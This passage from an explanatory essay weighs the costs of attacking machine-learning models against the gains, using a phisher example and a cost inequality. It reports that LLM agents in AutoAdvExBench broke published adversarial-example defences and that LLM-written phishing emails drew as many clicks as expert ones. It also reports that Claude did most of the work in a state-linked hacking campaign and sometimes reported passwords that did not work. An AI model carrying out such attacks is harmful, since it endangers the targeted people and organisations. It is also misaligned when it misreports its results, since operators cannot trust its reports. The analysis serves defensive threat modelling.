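If a language model could do 90% of the work of building the phisher's tool, the cost would fall from $4,000 to $400. The phisher would then earn $300 on the first page with the gradient method, twice as much as with cropping.

The most direct evidence comes from AutoAdvExBench, a 2025 benchmark by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues. It tests whether language models can break published defences against adversarial examples, normally a specialist's job, without human help. Their agent broke 75% of the defences written as teaching exercises but only 13% of those from real research code. Models have improved a lot since then, so the 13% is a poor guide to what attackers can automate now. OpenAI's automated attackers, described earlier, can evidently do at least some of the trial and error, though their success rates don't measure the human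 work that went into building them.

Evidence from ordinary cybercrime is clearer. In late 2024, Fred Heiding and colleagues sent phishing emails to 101 people who had agreed to take part in a study. Of those sent emails that a language model had researched and written by itself, 54% clicked, the same share as for emails by human experts, compared with 12% for a generic email. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude for 80–90% of the work in a hacking campaign against about 30 organisations. Few of the attacks succeeded, and people still had to check the results because Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work.

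These campaigns targeted people and ordinary computer systems rather than machine learning models. They support the idea that $L$ is falling for attackers in general but don't show how much it has fallen for poisoning or evasion. Cheaper labour also helps with the crude methods. A phisher could have a model produce hundreds of pages with different crops and fonts, and might then have even less reason to compute a gradient.

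### Where prices mislead

Cost measures are most useful for comparing several ways to reach the same goal. They can show that an attack with few queries took months of work, or that a defence merely moves the attacker to another method that costs nearly the same. A threat model that lists only queries or documents omits both facts.

The totals are much less reliable. Nobody outside a criminal group knows exactly what it pays for stolen accounts, and wages vary greatly between countries. If the phisher's labour cost a fifth as much, the tool would cost $800 to build and become the better choice from the second page instead of the eighth. Estimates of the penalty are even less reliable, because $q$ depends on how often the police catch people, and someone in a country that doesn't prosecute such crimes may treat $q$ as zero.

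A state might attack a model to read a rival's documents or influence what people believe, rather than to make money. $G$ then has no sensible dollar value, so the inequality can't show whether the attack is worthwhile. It can still suggest which method the state would try first, since even a government has a limited number of skilled people and would rather bribe a contractor than spend a year on an elegant attack if the bribe is more likely to work.

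Researchers could avoid much of this trouble by listing hours of work and computing time separately alongside the query budget described earlier, instead of giving one total. A bank and a defence ministry could then price the same attack differently, and recalculate when a new tool makes one of the items cheaper.
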